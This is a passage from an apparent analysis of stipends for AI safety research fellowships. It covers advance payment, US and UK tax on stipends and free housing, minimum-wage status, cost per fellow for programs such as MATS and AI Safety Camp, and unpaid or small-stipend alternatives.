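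An organizer can imitate this cheaply by keeping a small fund for unusual costs. Six childcare grants of $5,000 cost $30,000, while raising everyone's stipend by $1,000 costs $60,000 for a cohort of 60 and barely helps a parent. The organizer has to announce the fund before people apply, because a parent who assumes the program is unaffordable won't ask.

### Reimbursement and advance payment

Even when a program covers a cost in full, some fellows can't afford to join because they have to pay first. For example, a fellow moving to Berkeley might spend $1,200 on a flight, $400 on visa fees, $1,500 on the first month's rent and $1,500 on a deposit, a total of $4,600 before the first stipend payment arrives. They would get some of it back a few weeks later, but without savings they would have to borrow the money or turn down the offer, even though the stipend would easily have covered everything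 by the end of the program.

Claims procedures can make the wait worse. LAHP (2025), which funds doctoral students in London, normally requires them to claim expenses within one to three months of spending the money, and does not process late claims. The Cambridge program reimburses only standard visa applications, so a fellow whose offer came late would have to pay for faster processing themselves.

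Paying in advance removes most of the problem at little cost. In its *Practical Placement Information*, WCAIR promises to pay visiting researchers at the University of Dundee their stipends monthly in advance. It can also pay visa costs up front and deduct them from the stipend. The visitor receives no more money in total but no longer needs savings to get there. An organizer can do the same for a deposit by advancing $1,500 in the first week and deducting it from later payments.

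Advance payments move some risk to the organizer. If a fellow withdraws after receiving $3,000, the organizer may never recover it. One such loss in a cohort of 60 comes to $50 a fellow, which is a small expense compared with the harm of excluding people who can't pay their costs up front. Organizers can reduce the sums involved by booking flights themselves or paying flat allowances. STFC's *LTA Guidance 2026* (2026), from a British research council, has universities pay students on long placements a cost-of-living allowance on top of their stipend, without requiring receipts.

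Savings can also matter at the border. Pivotal warned fellows in its visa guide that British officials might ask for proof, such as six months of bank statements, that they could support themselves and had somewhere to stay. Pivotal's invitation letter, which gave details of the stipend, could also serve as evidence. A letter that states the amount and the payment dates is therefore useful to a fellow with little savings.

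### Income tax on stipends and free rooms

In the United States, a grant is tax-free only if the recipient is studying for a degree, and only the part spent on tuition, fees and required course materials is exempt, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants*. Grants for room, board and travel are taxable, and so is payment for research that a fellow must do as a condition of the grant. A MATS or Astra fellow who is an American taxpayer can therefore expect to owe tax on the whole stipend.

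Free housing is probably taxable too. Kent State University's *Scholarships & Fellowships* counts lodging, meals and most reimbursed travel as part of the value of a fellowship grant. If a room is worth $1,500 a month, twelve weeks of housing add about $4,150 to a fellow's taxable income. At a 22% rate, the fellow owes about $910 more in tax but receives no extra cash to pay it. Organizers who provide housing should tell fellows the dollar value assigned to it.

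The tax they owe depends on their other income. Newsroom America's *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026) gives the federal rates for a single person: nothing on the first $16,600, 10% on the next $12,800, 12% until taxable income reaches $52,025, and 22% from there to $109,125. A MATS fellow with no other income in 2027 would owe about $675 on the stipend and the room. One who earned $70,000 at a job during the rest of the year would owe about $5,140 on the same package. State tax would be extra, though small in the first case.

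US organizers generally don't withhold tax from grants to citizens and residents, so fellows have to set the money aside themselves and may have to make estimated payments during the year. Any estimated payment on income from the first quarter of 2027 is due on April 15, five days after the MATS program ends. A fellow who has spent the full stipend by then will need other money to pay it.

Britain exempts scholarships from income tax for people in full-time education. MRC LID's *Funding summary for 2022-23* (2023), for example, lists a tax-free doctoral stipend of £20,622 for 2023–24, paid monthly in advance. A LASR Labs fellow who isn't enrolled at a university probably can't use this exemption. If the £15,000 is taxable and the fellow has no other income that tax year, the personal allowance covers the first £12,570 and the tax is £486. If a job has used up the allowance, the tax is £3,000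 at the basic rate of 20%, and more for a high earner. GovAI calls its London payment a salary, which would normally mean National Insurance contributions as well.

### Fellows on a J-1 visa

Tax is more complicated for fellows who come to the United States on J-1 exchange visitor visas. According to the IRS's *J-1 visa status (exchange visitor)*, researchers on this visa can generally exclude their days in the country from the tax residency test for two calendar years, so most will be nonresidents for tax purposes. A partial calendar year counts as one of the two. A fellow who arrived for Astra in September 2026 used up the first year by the end of December, while a MATS fellow who arrives in January 2027 gets nearly two full years.

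Organizers have to withhold tax before paying a grant to a nonresident. The IRS's *Withholding federal income tax on scholarships, fellowships and grants* gives a standard rate of 30%, reduced to 14% for J-1 visitors if the grant comes from certain types of organization. UCLA generally withholds 30% from fellows who aren't studying for a degree, so organizers shouldn't assume that the lower rate applies. The law firm Day Pitney adds in *Scholarships Grants and Foreign Students Tax Compliance Tips for U.S. Institutions* that withholding covers payments in kind as well as in cash.

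If MATS had to withhold 30% of the combined value of the stipend and a room worth $1,500 a month, a fellow's weekly payment would fall from $1,600 to about $1,016. At 14%, it would fall to about $1,328.

The final tax may be lower than the amount withheld. FindLaw's *U.S. Taxation of Foreign Students and Scholars*, an undated legal guide, says fellowship grants are taxable at the ordinary graduated rates. FindLaw's *Tax Treaty Benefits for Foreign Students and Scholars*, also undated, says nonresident researchers can't take the standard deduction. Under those rules, the fellow in this example would owe about $2,550 in federal tax, and would get back about $720 if 14% was withheld or about $4,460 if 30% was withheld. But the fellow must file a return to get the refund, and *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) explains that tax on 2027 income is payable in 2028. Fellows from poorer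 backgrounds may have trouble waiting that long.

Tax treaties with more than 65 countries can reduce or remove the tax. The terms differ by country, and fellows who don't want to wait for a refund have to give the organizer the right form before payment. An organizer with many foreign fellows could save them a lot of money by sending these forms with the offer.

Nonresident fellows are exempt from some taxes. According to the IRS, nonresident researchers on J-1 visas owe no Social Security or Medicare tax on wages for authorized research, and nonresidents don't owe self-employment tax. The exemption for researchers doesn't cover a spouse who takes an ordinary job on a J-2 visa.

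According to UCLA's *Scholarships & Fellowships*, a grant counts as coming from the United States only if the payer is American and the activity takes place there. A British MATS fellow in London should therefore face no American withholding, though Britain may tax the money. MATS fellows used to receive their grants from AI Safety Support, which Constellation describes as an Australian charity, so grants to foreign fellows in Berkeley may also have been exempt from withholding. Neither organization gives this as a reason for the arrangement.

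### When a fellow is owed the minimum wage

The tax treatment of a stipend doesn't determine whether the fellow is an employee. In the United States, the federal minimum wage applies to employees, and courts decide whether a company's intern is one by asking whether the intern or the company benefits more from the arrangement. They consider whether the intern expects pay, whether the program resembles education and lasts only as long as the intern keeps learning, and whether the intern does work that paid staff would otherwise do. A fellow who chooses their own project and attends seminars is likely to count as a trainee, while one who spends four months on a company's research priorities has a better claim to be an employee.

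In Britain, the minimum wage covers "workers", a broader group than employees. Someone is usually a worker if they have agreed, even informally, to do work personally in return for money or another reward, and have to turn up for it. Calling them a fellow or a volunteer does not change this. Students are exempt during placements of up to a year that their British course requires, as are charity volunteers who receive only expenses.

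Current program rates make this question less urgent. Assuming a 40-hour week, LASR Labs pays about £28.85 an hour, GovAI £25 and Pivotal £16.67 at its lower rate. The British minimum wage is £12.71 for people aged 21 or over. MATS pays $40 an hour in Berkeley, where the minimum is around $20.

Participants' legal status matters much more for a program that pays very little. A British charity that gives volunteers a small stipend on top of their expenses could lose the minimum wage exemption for volunteers and owe them the full wage, about £6,600 for 13 weeks of full-time work. Under British rules, free housing counts toward that wage only up to a small daily amount, and free meals don't count at all. Cambridge's student program gives its scholars free college rooms and still sets their stipend in line with the minimum wage.

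Some fellowships avoid the uncertainty by employing their fellows. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* describes Claude Corps, a non-safety program that places fellows with nonprofits to help them use AI. Its fellows are employees of CodePath, an education nonprofit that handles their payroll, taxes and benefits. Employing fellows costs more and takes more administration, but they know their legal position and don't get a surprise tax bill.

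### What three fellows have left

The table below compares, by calendar month, a MATS fellow with a free room in Berkeley, an Astra fellow renting in Berkeley and a LASR Labs fellow renting in London. It assumes that a room in a shared home costs $1,500 a month in Berkeley and £1,100 in London. These are round figures, not market averages, and readers can replace them with the rents they find.

The table also assumes that the program provides most weekday meals and that each fellow earned enough elsewhere in the tax year to owe 22% on the stipend in the United States or 20% in Britain. It counts the free room as taxable income and leaves out state tax, National Insurance, and tax on meals and travel. It assumes that the fellow's lease at home costs $1,000 a month in the United States or £750 in Britain.

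| Per calendar month | Berkeley, free room | Berkeley, own rent | London, own rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $6,933 | $8,400 | £5,000 |
| Estimated income tax | $1,855 | $1,848 | £1,000 |
| Rent near the program | $0 | $1,500 | £1,100 |
| Other food | $300 | $300 | £200 |
| Left without a lease at home | $4,778 | $4,752 | £2,700 ($3,618) |
| Left with a lease at home | $3,778 | $3,752 | £1,950 ($2,613) |

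The two Berkeley fellows end up almost equal because $1,500 is very close to the break-even rent of $1,470. Tax doesn't change the break-even rent if the room is taxable at its market rent. If the fellow owed tax only on the cash, the break-even rent would drop to about $1,140, and the free room would be the better deal for almost anyone who had to move.

Which program leaves a fellow with more money depends on their housing. If the Astra fellow rented a studio for $2,400, they would have $3,852 left each month, $926 less than the MATS fellow. But someone who already rents in Berkeley for $1,500 and turns down the free room would have $3,608 left each month at MATS and $4,752 at Astra.

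The London fellow has the least left, £2,700 a month, because their stipend is worth about $6,700 a month, slightly less than the MATS fellow's, and their rent is almost as high as the Astra fellow's. By the end of the program, they would have £8,100, enough for a few months of job hunting. On the same assumptions, a Pivotal fellow with £6,000 and the full housing allowance would have about £1,780 a month left.

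The increase in LASR Labs' stipend matters most to fellows with higher costs. A fellow might bring a partner who has no income, rent a flat for £1,900 a month and keep a lease at home for £750 a month. On the £11,000 that LASR Labs paid in summer 2026, they would have had about £83 a month left after tax, rent and their own food, not enough to feed the partner. On £15,000, they would have £1,150 a month left.

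Fellows with no other income, such as students, keep more of their stipend than the table shows. Over the whole program, a student would pay about $4,460 less in federal tax at MATS, and about £2,500 less in tax at LASR Labs, than the fellow in the table. An engineer who takes a three-month break from a well-paid job keeps less of the same stipend than a student does, and probably pays more rent at home.

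## What a higher stipend costs in places

With a fixed budget, an organizer who pays fellows more can take fewer of them. The number of places is the budget left after fixed costs, such as core staff, divided by the cost of each additional fellow. That cost includes the stipend, housing, meals, travel, desk space and computing.

Suppose a program has $2 million to spend on fellows and each one costs $40,000, including a $15,000 stipend, so it can fund 50 places. Raising the stipend by a third, to $20,000, raises the full cost per fellow by an eighth, to $45,000, and leaves 44 places. An organizer who looked only at the $750,000 spent on stipends would expect 37 places, and might reject the raise because they thought it would eliminate 13 places instead of 6. The same mistake would lead them to overestimate how many places a stipend cut would add.

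### The 18 extra places at MATS

MATS said that cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it take about 18 more fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 than the old rate would have.

Over ten 40-hour weeks, the cut reduced the stipend from $16,000 to $12,000. Stipends for 63 people at the lower rate cost $756,000, which would have paid for 47 people at the higher rate. The difference of 16 people is close to what MATS said.

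This calculation treats the stipend money as separate from the rest of the program's funding, as it was. AI Safety Support paid the stipends, and Open Philanthropy gave it $732,631 for that winter's program. If all of that went on stipends, it was enough for 61 people at $12,000 each or 45 at $16,000. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative held the money for the rest of the program. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,641,368 for MATS, more than three times as much, though some of this may have been for running costs beyond that winter.

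But the extra fellows also needed rooms, food and desks. Counting those requires the full cost per fellow, for which MATS has given two figures on its fundraising page. One is about $35,000, excluding staff time. The other is $22,400, the cost per fellow of adding 8.5 fellows to the winter 2023–24 cohort with money from small donors. The table shows how many places the cut adds under each assumption, if the budget covers 63 fellows at $30 an hour.

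| What the organizer holds fixed | Cost per fellow at $40 an hour | Cost per fellow at $30 an hour | Places at $40 | Places at $30 | Extra places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend money only | $16,000 | $12,000 | 47 | 63 | 16 |
| All spending on fellows, at $22,400 each | $26,400 | $22,400 | 53 | 63 | 10 |
| All spending on fellows, at $35,000 each | $39,000 | $35,000 | 56 | 63 | 7 |

The middle row is calculated as if the $22,400 includes the stipend. It may not, since another organization paid the stipends. Adding $12,000 for the stipend gives $34,400, almost the same as the $35,000 figure, which would explain why two estimates from about the same time are so far apart. In that case, the bottom row is the better guide.

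The figure of 18 is roughly right for AI Safety Support's grant alone, but about two to three times too high for what the stipend cut saved overall. On these figures, housing and supporting 16 extra people cost between $170,000 and $370,000, which MATS or its donors also had to pay. For a donor who funds both stipends and housing, as Open Philanthropy did, the cut paid for seven to ten places.

MATS knew of one person the stipend had deterred, which looks like a small loss compared with even seven places. But the true number could be much higher, because people who decide not to apply rarely explain why.

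### What a fellow costs now

MATS's cost for each additional fellow has risen a lot. It was $24,400 in summer 2024. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, asked donors for $35,000 per additional fellow for summer 2025 and gave a figure of $40,800 for the 2026 programs.

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. If the $40,800 covers all of this, the stipend was 37% of the cost and compute was 29%.

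The raise for winter 2027 increases the stipend by 28%, to $19,200. If nothing else changed, each fellow would cost $45,000, and a budget for 120 fellows at the old stipend (the number Kidd was aiming for in summer 2026) would cover about 109, or about 9% fewer.

The compute budget, however, rose from $4,000 per four weeks in summer 2026 to $8,000 a month in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and technical fellows can now have up to $16,000 a month. A technical fellow who spent the maximum over 12 weeks would use $48,000, which is $36,000 more than in summer and over eight times the increase in the stipend. If every fellow did that and the money came out of the same budget, the number of places would fall from 120 to 60.

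Money for compute may well not come out of the same budget as stipends. Open Philanthropy made separate grants of $2,321,550 for the research projects of MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort. Even so, an organizer looking for money to fund more places should check how much compute fellows use before cutting their stipends.

Few organizers publish enough information for others to repeat these calculations. Of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters (2026) audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, only one published a full cost per outcome, such as the cost per participant who went on to work in the field.

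Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the clearest breakdown, for a smaller three-month program that ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. It puts the cost at about $20,500 a fellow, half of what MATS spends. The stipend takes 46%, or about $9,400. Housing takes 10%, research managers 9%, travel 5% and meals 4%. Another 14% goes to the organization that holds the money and to a reserve. Compute takes only 2%, which explains more of the difference from MATS than the lower stipend does.

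The Cape Town organizers had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because they thought six was too few to build a useful network. Lower stipends would hardly have helped, and a small program that wants to double in size needs another donor. Cutting stipends by a quarter would have saved about $14,000 in total, which isn't enough for a seventh fellow. Even with no stipends, the money would have covered only 11 fellows, or perhaps 12 if the fees and the reserve had shrunk in proportion.

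### When an extra place is worth little

Places differ in usefulness, mainly because of mentors' time, but the formula counts them all equally. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so their hours don't appear in any cost per fellow, but 95% of its mentors in winter 2023–24 said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. If those projects are valuable, the field gives up more for a place than the $22,400 the program spends on it.

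That winter, MATS said it was short of money and couldn't admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so it could have used the extra places. It is less clear whether money or mentors are the limit now. In the discussion below Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and that even slightly weaker fellows could do a lot of harm by wasting the best mentors' time. An organizer short of strong mentors gains little from lowering the stipend, because it has nobody good to supervise the extra fellows the savings would fund.

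Extra places are also worth little if the next applicants are much weaker. This is unlikely at a big program. MATS had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024, and going from 54 places to 60 would have meant accepting 4.9% of them instead of 4.4%. The problem is more serious for a program that needs, say, people with a background in both chip design and export law, because it may have only six good applicants.

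How much weaker the next applicants are also depends on how well organizers can rank them. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average." If selection is that unreliable, programs narrowly reject some people who would excel, and more places would let some of them in. A selector for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps around the world, disagreed and couldn't recall anyone admitted with a rating in the bottom tenth who then performed in the top tenth. But the bottom tenth of a 15-person cohort is only one or two people, so there have been few chances to see this happen.

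Finally, there may be no jobs for more graduates. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of senior people. If so, extra fellows may just compete with the rest of their cohort for the same jobs.

### A break-even example

Suppose a program has 60 places at $40,000 each and raises its stipend by $4,000. Its $2.4 million budget would then cover 54 fellows instead of 60. In return, the program would gain a few strong candidates who would have turned down the old stipend.

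Suppose the raise keeps three of the strong candidates. Without it, the organizer would fill their places with the next three applicants and also keep the six places lost to the raise, so the choice is between three strong fellows and nine ordinary ones. The raise is worthwhile if each strong fellow is worth more than three ordinary ones. In general, each strong fellow has to be worth more than 1 + (places lost ÷ strong candidates kept) ordinary fellows.

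| Strong candidates the raise keeps | Break-even value of each, in ordinary fellows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 |

Accounting for mentors' time reduces how much more each strong fellow must contribute for a smaller cohort to match a larger one. If an ordinary fellow contributes 1 unit of value and supervising any fellow takes mentor time worth half a unit, nine ordinary fellows add a net 4.5 units. Three strong fellows match that if each contributes 2 units, rather than the 3 needed when mentors' time is ignored.

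The same method works for the MATS cut, but the result depends heavily on whether the cut added 16 places or 7. In MATS's survey, 15% of alumni would have refused $30 an hour. If the stipend money was the only constraint, MATS lost 7 of 47 fellows and gained 16 places, so the cut was a mistake only if each person lost was worth more than three replacements. If the whole budget was fixed at $35,000 a fellow, MATS lost about 8 of 56 and gained 7 places, which lowers the threshold to a little under two replacements. MATS could be fairly relaxed about the first threshold, but the second is low enough that it should have wanted to know who the 15% were.

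Differences of that size are plausible. The ML4Good selector had the rough impression that the top three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. On average, each of those three would then have more impact than four of the others. If the people who would refuse a low stipend are mostly that good, even a fairly expensive raise is worth it.

Thomas-Walters makes the good point in reply that the best applicants are also the most likely to get into the field without any program. If a strong candidate is worth four ordinary fellows but would have achieved three-quarters of that anyway, the program adds only as much as it would by training one ordinary person who had no other way in, and the case for the raise disappears. Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, and that anyone with a better option would presumably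 take it. This is a reason to think the program adds something for strong candidates, but nobody has published the comparison with rejected applicants needed to establish how much.

An organizer can at least find out how many strong candidates a raise would keep. If ten people declined last year's offers and two of them cited money, a raise that eliminates six places makes sense only if each of those two is worth four ordinary fellows. If none of them cited money, the money is probably better spent on places, unless the stipend seems to have deterred people from applying.

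### What funders say

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, gives organizers little guidance on stipends. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for fellowships, bootcamps and courses, and names MATS among the programs it has funded, but sets no stipend level or maximum cost per fellow.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, published under Coefficient Giving's old name, gave slightly more specific criteria for AI governance projects. These included whether the budget was "reasonable and well-justified" for the project's goals, and they took into account what the project required of other people, such as collaborators' time. By that standard, an organizer who cuts stipends to add fellows also has to justify the extra mentoring hours. First grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year, enough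 for four to 49 fellows at MATS's 2026 cost per fellow. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline of January 25, 2026, but the general call for training programs has no closing date.

Nothing in either call suggests that a high stipend would count against a proposal. One of the grantmaker's staff has written that paying a fellow for three months isn't very expensive given how much a good program can change a career. Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail several times, according to Kidd, but hasn't published the results, so other organizers can't see whether it thinks MATS pays too much or too little.

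MATS itself has pointed out that its budget isn't really fixed, because a lower cost per fellow might encourage people to donate. This is most plausible for small donors, who can see what their money buys. The $190,000 or so that paid for 8.5 extra fellows at $22,400 each would have paid for about seven if each had cost $4,000 more. But the effect can't be very strong, since MATS's cost per additional fellow rose by two-thirds between summer 2024 and 2026, while MATS grew to 100 fellows per cohort and added a third annual cohort.

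An organizer who is unsure whether to offer a higher stipend or more places can ask the donor by submitting one budget with two stipend levels and the number of places at each.

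## Running a program with little or no pay

One of the stipend levels in a program's budget could be zero. Several established programs pay participants little or nothing and still have far more applicants than places. Most of these programs are remote and part-time, so participants can keep a job or finish a degree while they try out research.

### Unpaid research in spare hours

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs mentees with professional researchers for three months. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, which gives the terms for spring 2026, mentees choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, and many have no research experience. The terms don't include a stipend, and the only cash comes from prizes for the best posters and talks. These prizes totaled $7,000 the year before. In older answers for applicants, SPAR wrote that it was exploring ways to fund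 mentees but told applicants not to expect a change that round.

For fall 2025, SPAR planned to take over 200 mentees on more than 80 projects. A MATS organizer later said that SPAR's latest round had about 300 people, roughly three times a MATS cohort, and that programs can grow more easily when they are remote, take part-timers and don't pay stipends. For spring 2026, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects. Demand is high even without pay. SPAR's *Advice for applying* mentions one project that drew 249 applications.

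Programs save a lot of money by not paying mentees. A mentee who works 10 hours a week for 13 weeks would earn $5,200 at MATS's rate of $40 an hour. Paying that to 300 people would cost $1.56 million a round, about what MATS expected to spend on 38 additional fellows in 2026.

The MATS organizer would also bet that the average SPAR participant's research has much less impact than the average MATS fellow's. That may well be true, but a fair comparison would have to account for hours as well as cost, since a SPAR mentee working 10 hours a week puts in 130 hours in total and a MATS fellow puts in 480.

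Going without pay is much easier for part-time participants. Someone who earns $50,000 a year would lose $12,500 by taking three months of unpaid leave, but would give up only free time by doing research in the evenings. ARENA's bootcamp is unpaid and full-time, but it lasts only about five weeks. Sydney AI Safety runs a part-time fellowship, partly in person, and can't offer stipends or accommodation. It tells applicants this in a list of reasons why the program may not suit them, so people who need the money know not to apply.

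### AI Safety Camp's money troubles

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program that has tried several levels of pay. It relies on people with some research experience, rather than well-known mentors, to propose and lead projects. The organizers help these research leads improve their plans, and the leads then interview and choose their own teammates. The January to April 2026 edition required leads to spend at least 10 hours a week on their projects.

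AI Safety Camp's organizers keep the entry bar low on purpose. In the comments on one of the camp's funding appeals, Linda Linsefors, then an organizer, argued that MATS and similar programs can't select perfectly, so a more open program will find good people they missed. She added that some people can't take time off for a full-time program. But openness can put off funders. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was excited about only a small fraction of its teams and recommended against a grant.

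The camp's pay has depended mostly on what donors would fund. Some of its earlier grants came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case anyone demanded this money back, and in June 2023 it had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and her co-organizer, Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition in early 2024 as volunteers.

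The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, but the money was earmarked for stipends, so it could pay participants but not organizers. The edition had 130 participants, so an equal split would have been about $760 each.

Ellen and Linsefors warned that they couldn't work unpaid again, and gave donors two example budgets for the tenth edition. The cheaper budget, $58,000, would pay two organizers for four months, with no stipends and no continuous support for teams. The normal budget, $313,000, included $185,000 for stipends. Donors gave $65,500 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and the organizers later found money for their back pay.

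The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 and cost $189,000, less than the 2026 cost of five additional MATS fellows. The total included $110,000 for three organizers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends.

#### The plan to pay everyone who asked

In December 2024, Ellen offered donors four levels of funding in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The last column of the table shows the additional money at each level divided by the number of additional projects.

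| Amount raised | Projects | What the additional money pays for | Cost per additional project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | A basic income for two organizers, but no full program | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | 25 | Two organizers' salaries for a full program | About $1,670 |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends | $46,000 |

The stipends were $1,500 per research lead and $1,000 per team member for the whole program, plus 9% in administrative fees. Only participants who said the money would help their work would get a stipend. A lead who worked the minimum of 10 hours a week for 13 weeks would receive about $11.50 an hour, and one who worked more hours would receive less per hour.

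The $230,000 for stipends roughly matches these rates. Forty leads and 150 team members would cost $210,000, or $228,900 with fees. But Ellen wrote that the money would support "150+ people's work," which may include the leads. If so, the total would be about $185,000, which is $45,000 less than the request.

Ellen argued that stipends would also reduce organizers' workload, which is why the top funding level allows five more projects. Five more projects at $46,000 each don't justify the expense on their own, so the stipends are worth funding only if they also improve the other 35 projects.

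The appeal raised $45,115, enough for the second level but far less than the stipends required. One commenter suspected that the $300,000 goal had put off small donors, who might have thought their money wouldn't make a difference even though $15,000 was enough to keep the camp going.

When AI Safety Camp invited people to lead projects in 2026, it had no money for stipends and said that any new grant would fund them only for participants in low-income countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. The camp planned to spend the matching money on these stipends, teams' expenses and a $10,000 salary raise. It had raised $20,000 toward the match at one point, so some participants may have received stipends, but most probably worked for free.

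AI Safety Camp's budget for its twelfth edition no longer includes stipends at any level. Under the 2024 plan, a lead and four teammates could have received $5,500 in total. For the twelfth edition, the camp asked for up to $126,000 for salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. It also asked for another $54,000 to help it plan further ahead.

### Small stipends as a commitment device

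Ellen gave donors two reasons to pay stipends: they act as a commitment device, and they let young researchers concentrate on research without taking side jobs.

The second reason is believable, but $1,000 replaces little paid work in a rich country. Over 13 weeks it comes to $77 a week, or about five hours' pay at $15 an hour. Where wages are much lower, it might replace a part-time job.

A commitment device penalizes people for abandoning a plan. A stipend does this only if people who quit lose some of it, for example because the program holds back half until they submit a final report. Ellen's plan gave the order in which groups would receive money, but no rule for participants who left halfway. If the camp pays everything at the start, the stipend can only create a sense of obligation, which may be enough for some people but is weaker than the term "commitment device" suggests.

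The experience of Chris Leong, who led a research project at the camp, fits the second reason better than the first. Leong wrote below Ellen's appeal that the stipend reduced financial stress and made it easier to focus, but credited the weekly team meetings, which cost the program nothing, with providing accountability. Leong recalled several times when the meetings led to work that would otherwise have waited until the next day.

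No published figures compare dropout in paid and unpaid AI safety programs, so nobody knows whether small stipends keep people from quitting. AI Safety Camp could make a rough comparison from its tenth edition, in which some team members received $1,000 and others asked but didn't get it. However, the two groups lived in different countries and would differ in other ways too. Choosing recipients by lottery from those who ask would be a fairer test. It would probably take several editions, because with only 40 people in each group, even a fall in dropout from 30% to 15% could be luck.

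The camp's budgets without stipends imply a cost of very roughly $450 to $700 per participant. If a similar program spends $600 per participant and 70% of them finish, each finisher costs about $860. Adding a $1,000 stipend would raise that to $1,600 even if everyone finished. At these amounts, the stipend could lower the cost per finisher only if fewer than 38% of participants would finish without it.

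This leaves out the benefit of sparing the rest of the team the harm a dropout does, and any improvement in the work of people who would have finished anyway. Those benefits would have to be large to justify the stipend. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organizers commissioned, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. At that rate, giving everyone $1,000 adds $10,000 to $20,000 to the cost of each new researcher. Arb's preliminary estimate of the camp's total cost per new researcher was $12,000 to $30,000.

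Unpaid programs have cheaper ways than stipends to keep participants from dropping out. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing, describes SPAR as a volunteer program that requires a midterm report and a final report. Its mentees can present their work to potential employers at the end. A program could also require a deposit and refund it to participants who finish, but this would be hardest on people without savings.

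### Stipends on request

An organizer who can't pay everyone could offer stipends only to those who ask. In 2023, 35% of MATS alumni reported that they would have participated for free. If the same share of a 150-person program declined a $1,000 stipend, the program would save about $52,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because people who don't need the money have no reason to turn it down.

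Restricting stipends to participants who requested them didn't limit AI Safety Camp's costs enough. A former participant who wrote about the camp's fundraising said it turned down 81 stipend requests for the 2025 edition. An organizer said that 42 participants from low-income countries had asked for stipends and were offered $1,000 each. Paying the other 81 would have cost more than the camp's entire stipend bill for that edition.

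Country of residence is easy to check, and applicants don't have to describe their finances to a stranger. The organizer said a handful of the 42 had written that money was tight, and guessed that the stipends had mostly gone to people who could use them to focus. But country is a crude measure of need. The former participant objected that a student in Cambridge might struggle to buy groceries while a student in a poorer country gets money from their parents.

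People can overstate their need without lying. A former participant asked for a stipend of about $900 at an earlier edition of the camp because they were still waiting for grantmakers to decide on their salary for the next ten months. The salary came through and they kept the stipend. They now think the camp should have spent the money on keeping itself going. A form that asks whether a stipend "would help" invites overstatement, because almost anyone can truthfully answer yes. It is better to ask whether the person could take part without one.

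Organizers can also ask for a short explanation. Reviewing all 123 requests at half an hour each would take about 62 hours. That is roughly $2,500 of staff time at the $7,000 a month the camp budgeted for an organizer. The camp would recover this cost if the review ruled out three people who didn't need the money. But longer forms discourage people who do need it, especially if they are embarrassed to ask.

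The organizer can wait until after admission to ask who needs money, and keep the answers from research leads and mentors. Applicants who are asked earlier may hide their need if they think it could count against them, and a lead who picks a team shouldn't know which candidates would cost the program $1,000. Applicants still need to know in advance that the money exists and roughly how likely they are to get it. Someone who can't take part without a stipend gains little from a place if they find out only a week before the start whether they'll be paid.

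If the money won't cover every request, the organizer needs an order of priority. Ellen's plan put research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. Leads probably came first because a whole team depends on each one.

### Paying people to attend reading courses

The question of whether to pay participants also comes up in introductory courses, where the sums are even smaller. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, runs "introductory fellowships" in which small groups read and discuss its main ideas. An organizer argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that groups should normally pay people to take part, but by January 2023 had decided that they shouldn't, partly because of comments on the post.

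The organizer originally argued that paying participants would attract people who thought they had no time, encourage them to finish, and make the course look more serious. One participant had said their family would take the course more seriously if it paid. The organizer conceded that the evidence on college students generally shows no effect of financial incentives on completion, but expected a short course to be different.

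The organizer also objected that people might come for the money, that it seems odd to pay someone to read moral arguments, and that a movement devoted to helping others would be spending money on its own members. Commenters added that a series of free seminars isn't a fellowship in the usual sense, so groups should change the name instead of adding pay. One suggested spending the money on tutors or prizes. Another wanted to hear from a University of Pennsylvania group that had paid participants the term before, since its experience would be the most useful evidence.

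The organizer's case for payment rested partly on a calculation that compared the cost of the stipend with the value of the whole course, not with the value the stipend added. Effective altruist organizations had estimated the value of their recent hires, and the lower median estimate was $77,000 a year, enough to pay 308 participants $250 each. But the stipend is worth paying only if, for every 308 participants paid, it leads to at least one hire who wouldn't have come, or wouldn't have finished, without it. Organizers of research programs may make the same mistake if they defend a stipend by pointing to the careers of people who would have joined anyway.

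Some of the objections to paying participants are much weaker for research programs. The *Better Futures Fellowship*, a free remote course with a project phase, takes about 45 to 65 hours over nine weeks. Most people can fit that around a job, but not the 480 hours of a MATS fellowship. Not paying participants is also harder to justify the more their work benefits other people. People who attend a reading group mainly benefit themselves, while a SPAR mentee helps a mentor with a project the mentor wants done.

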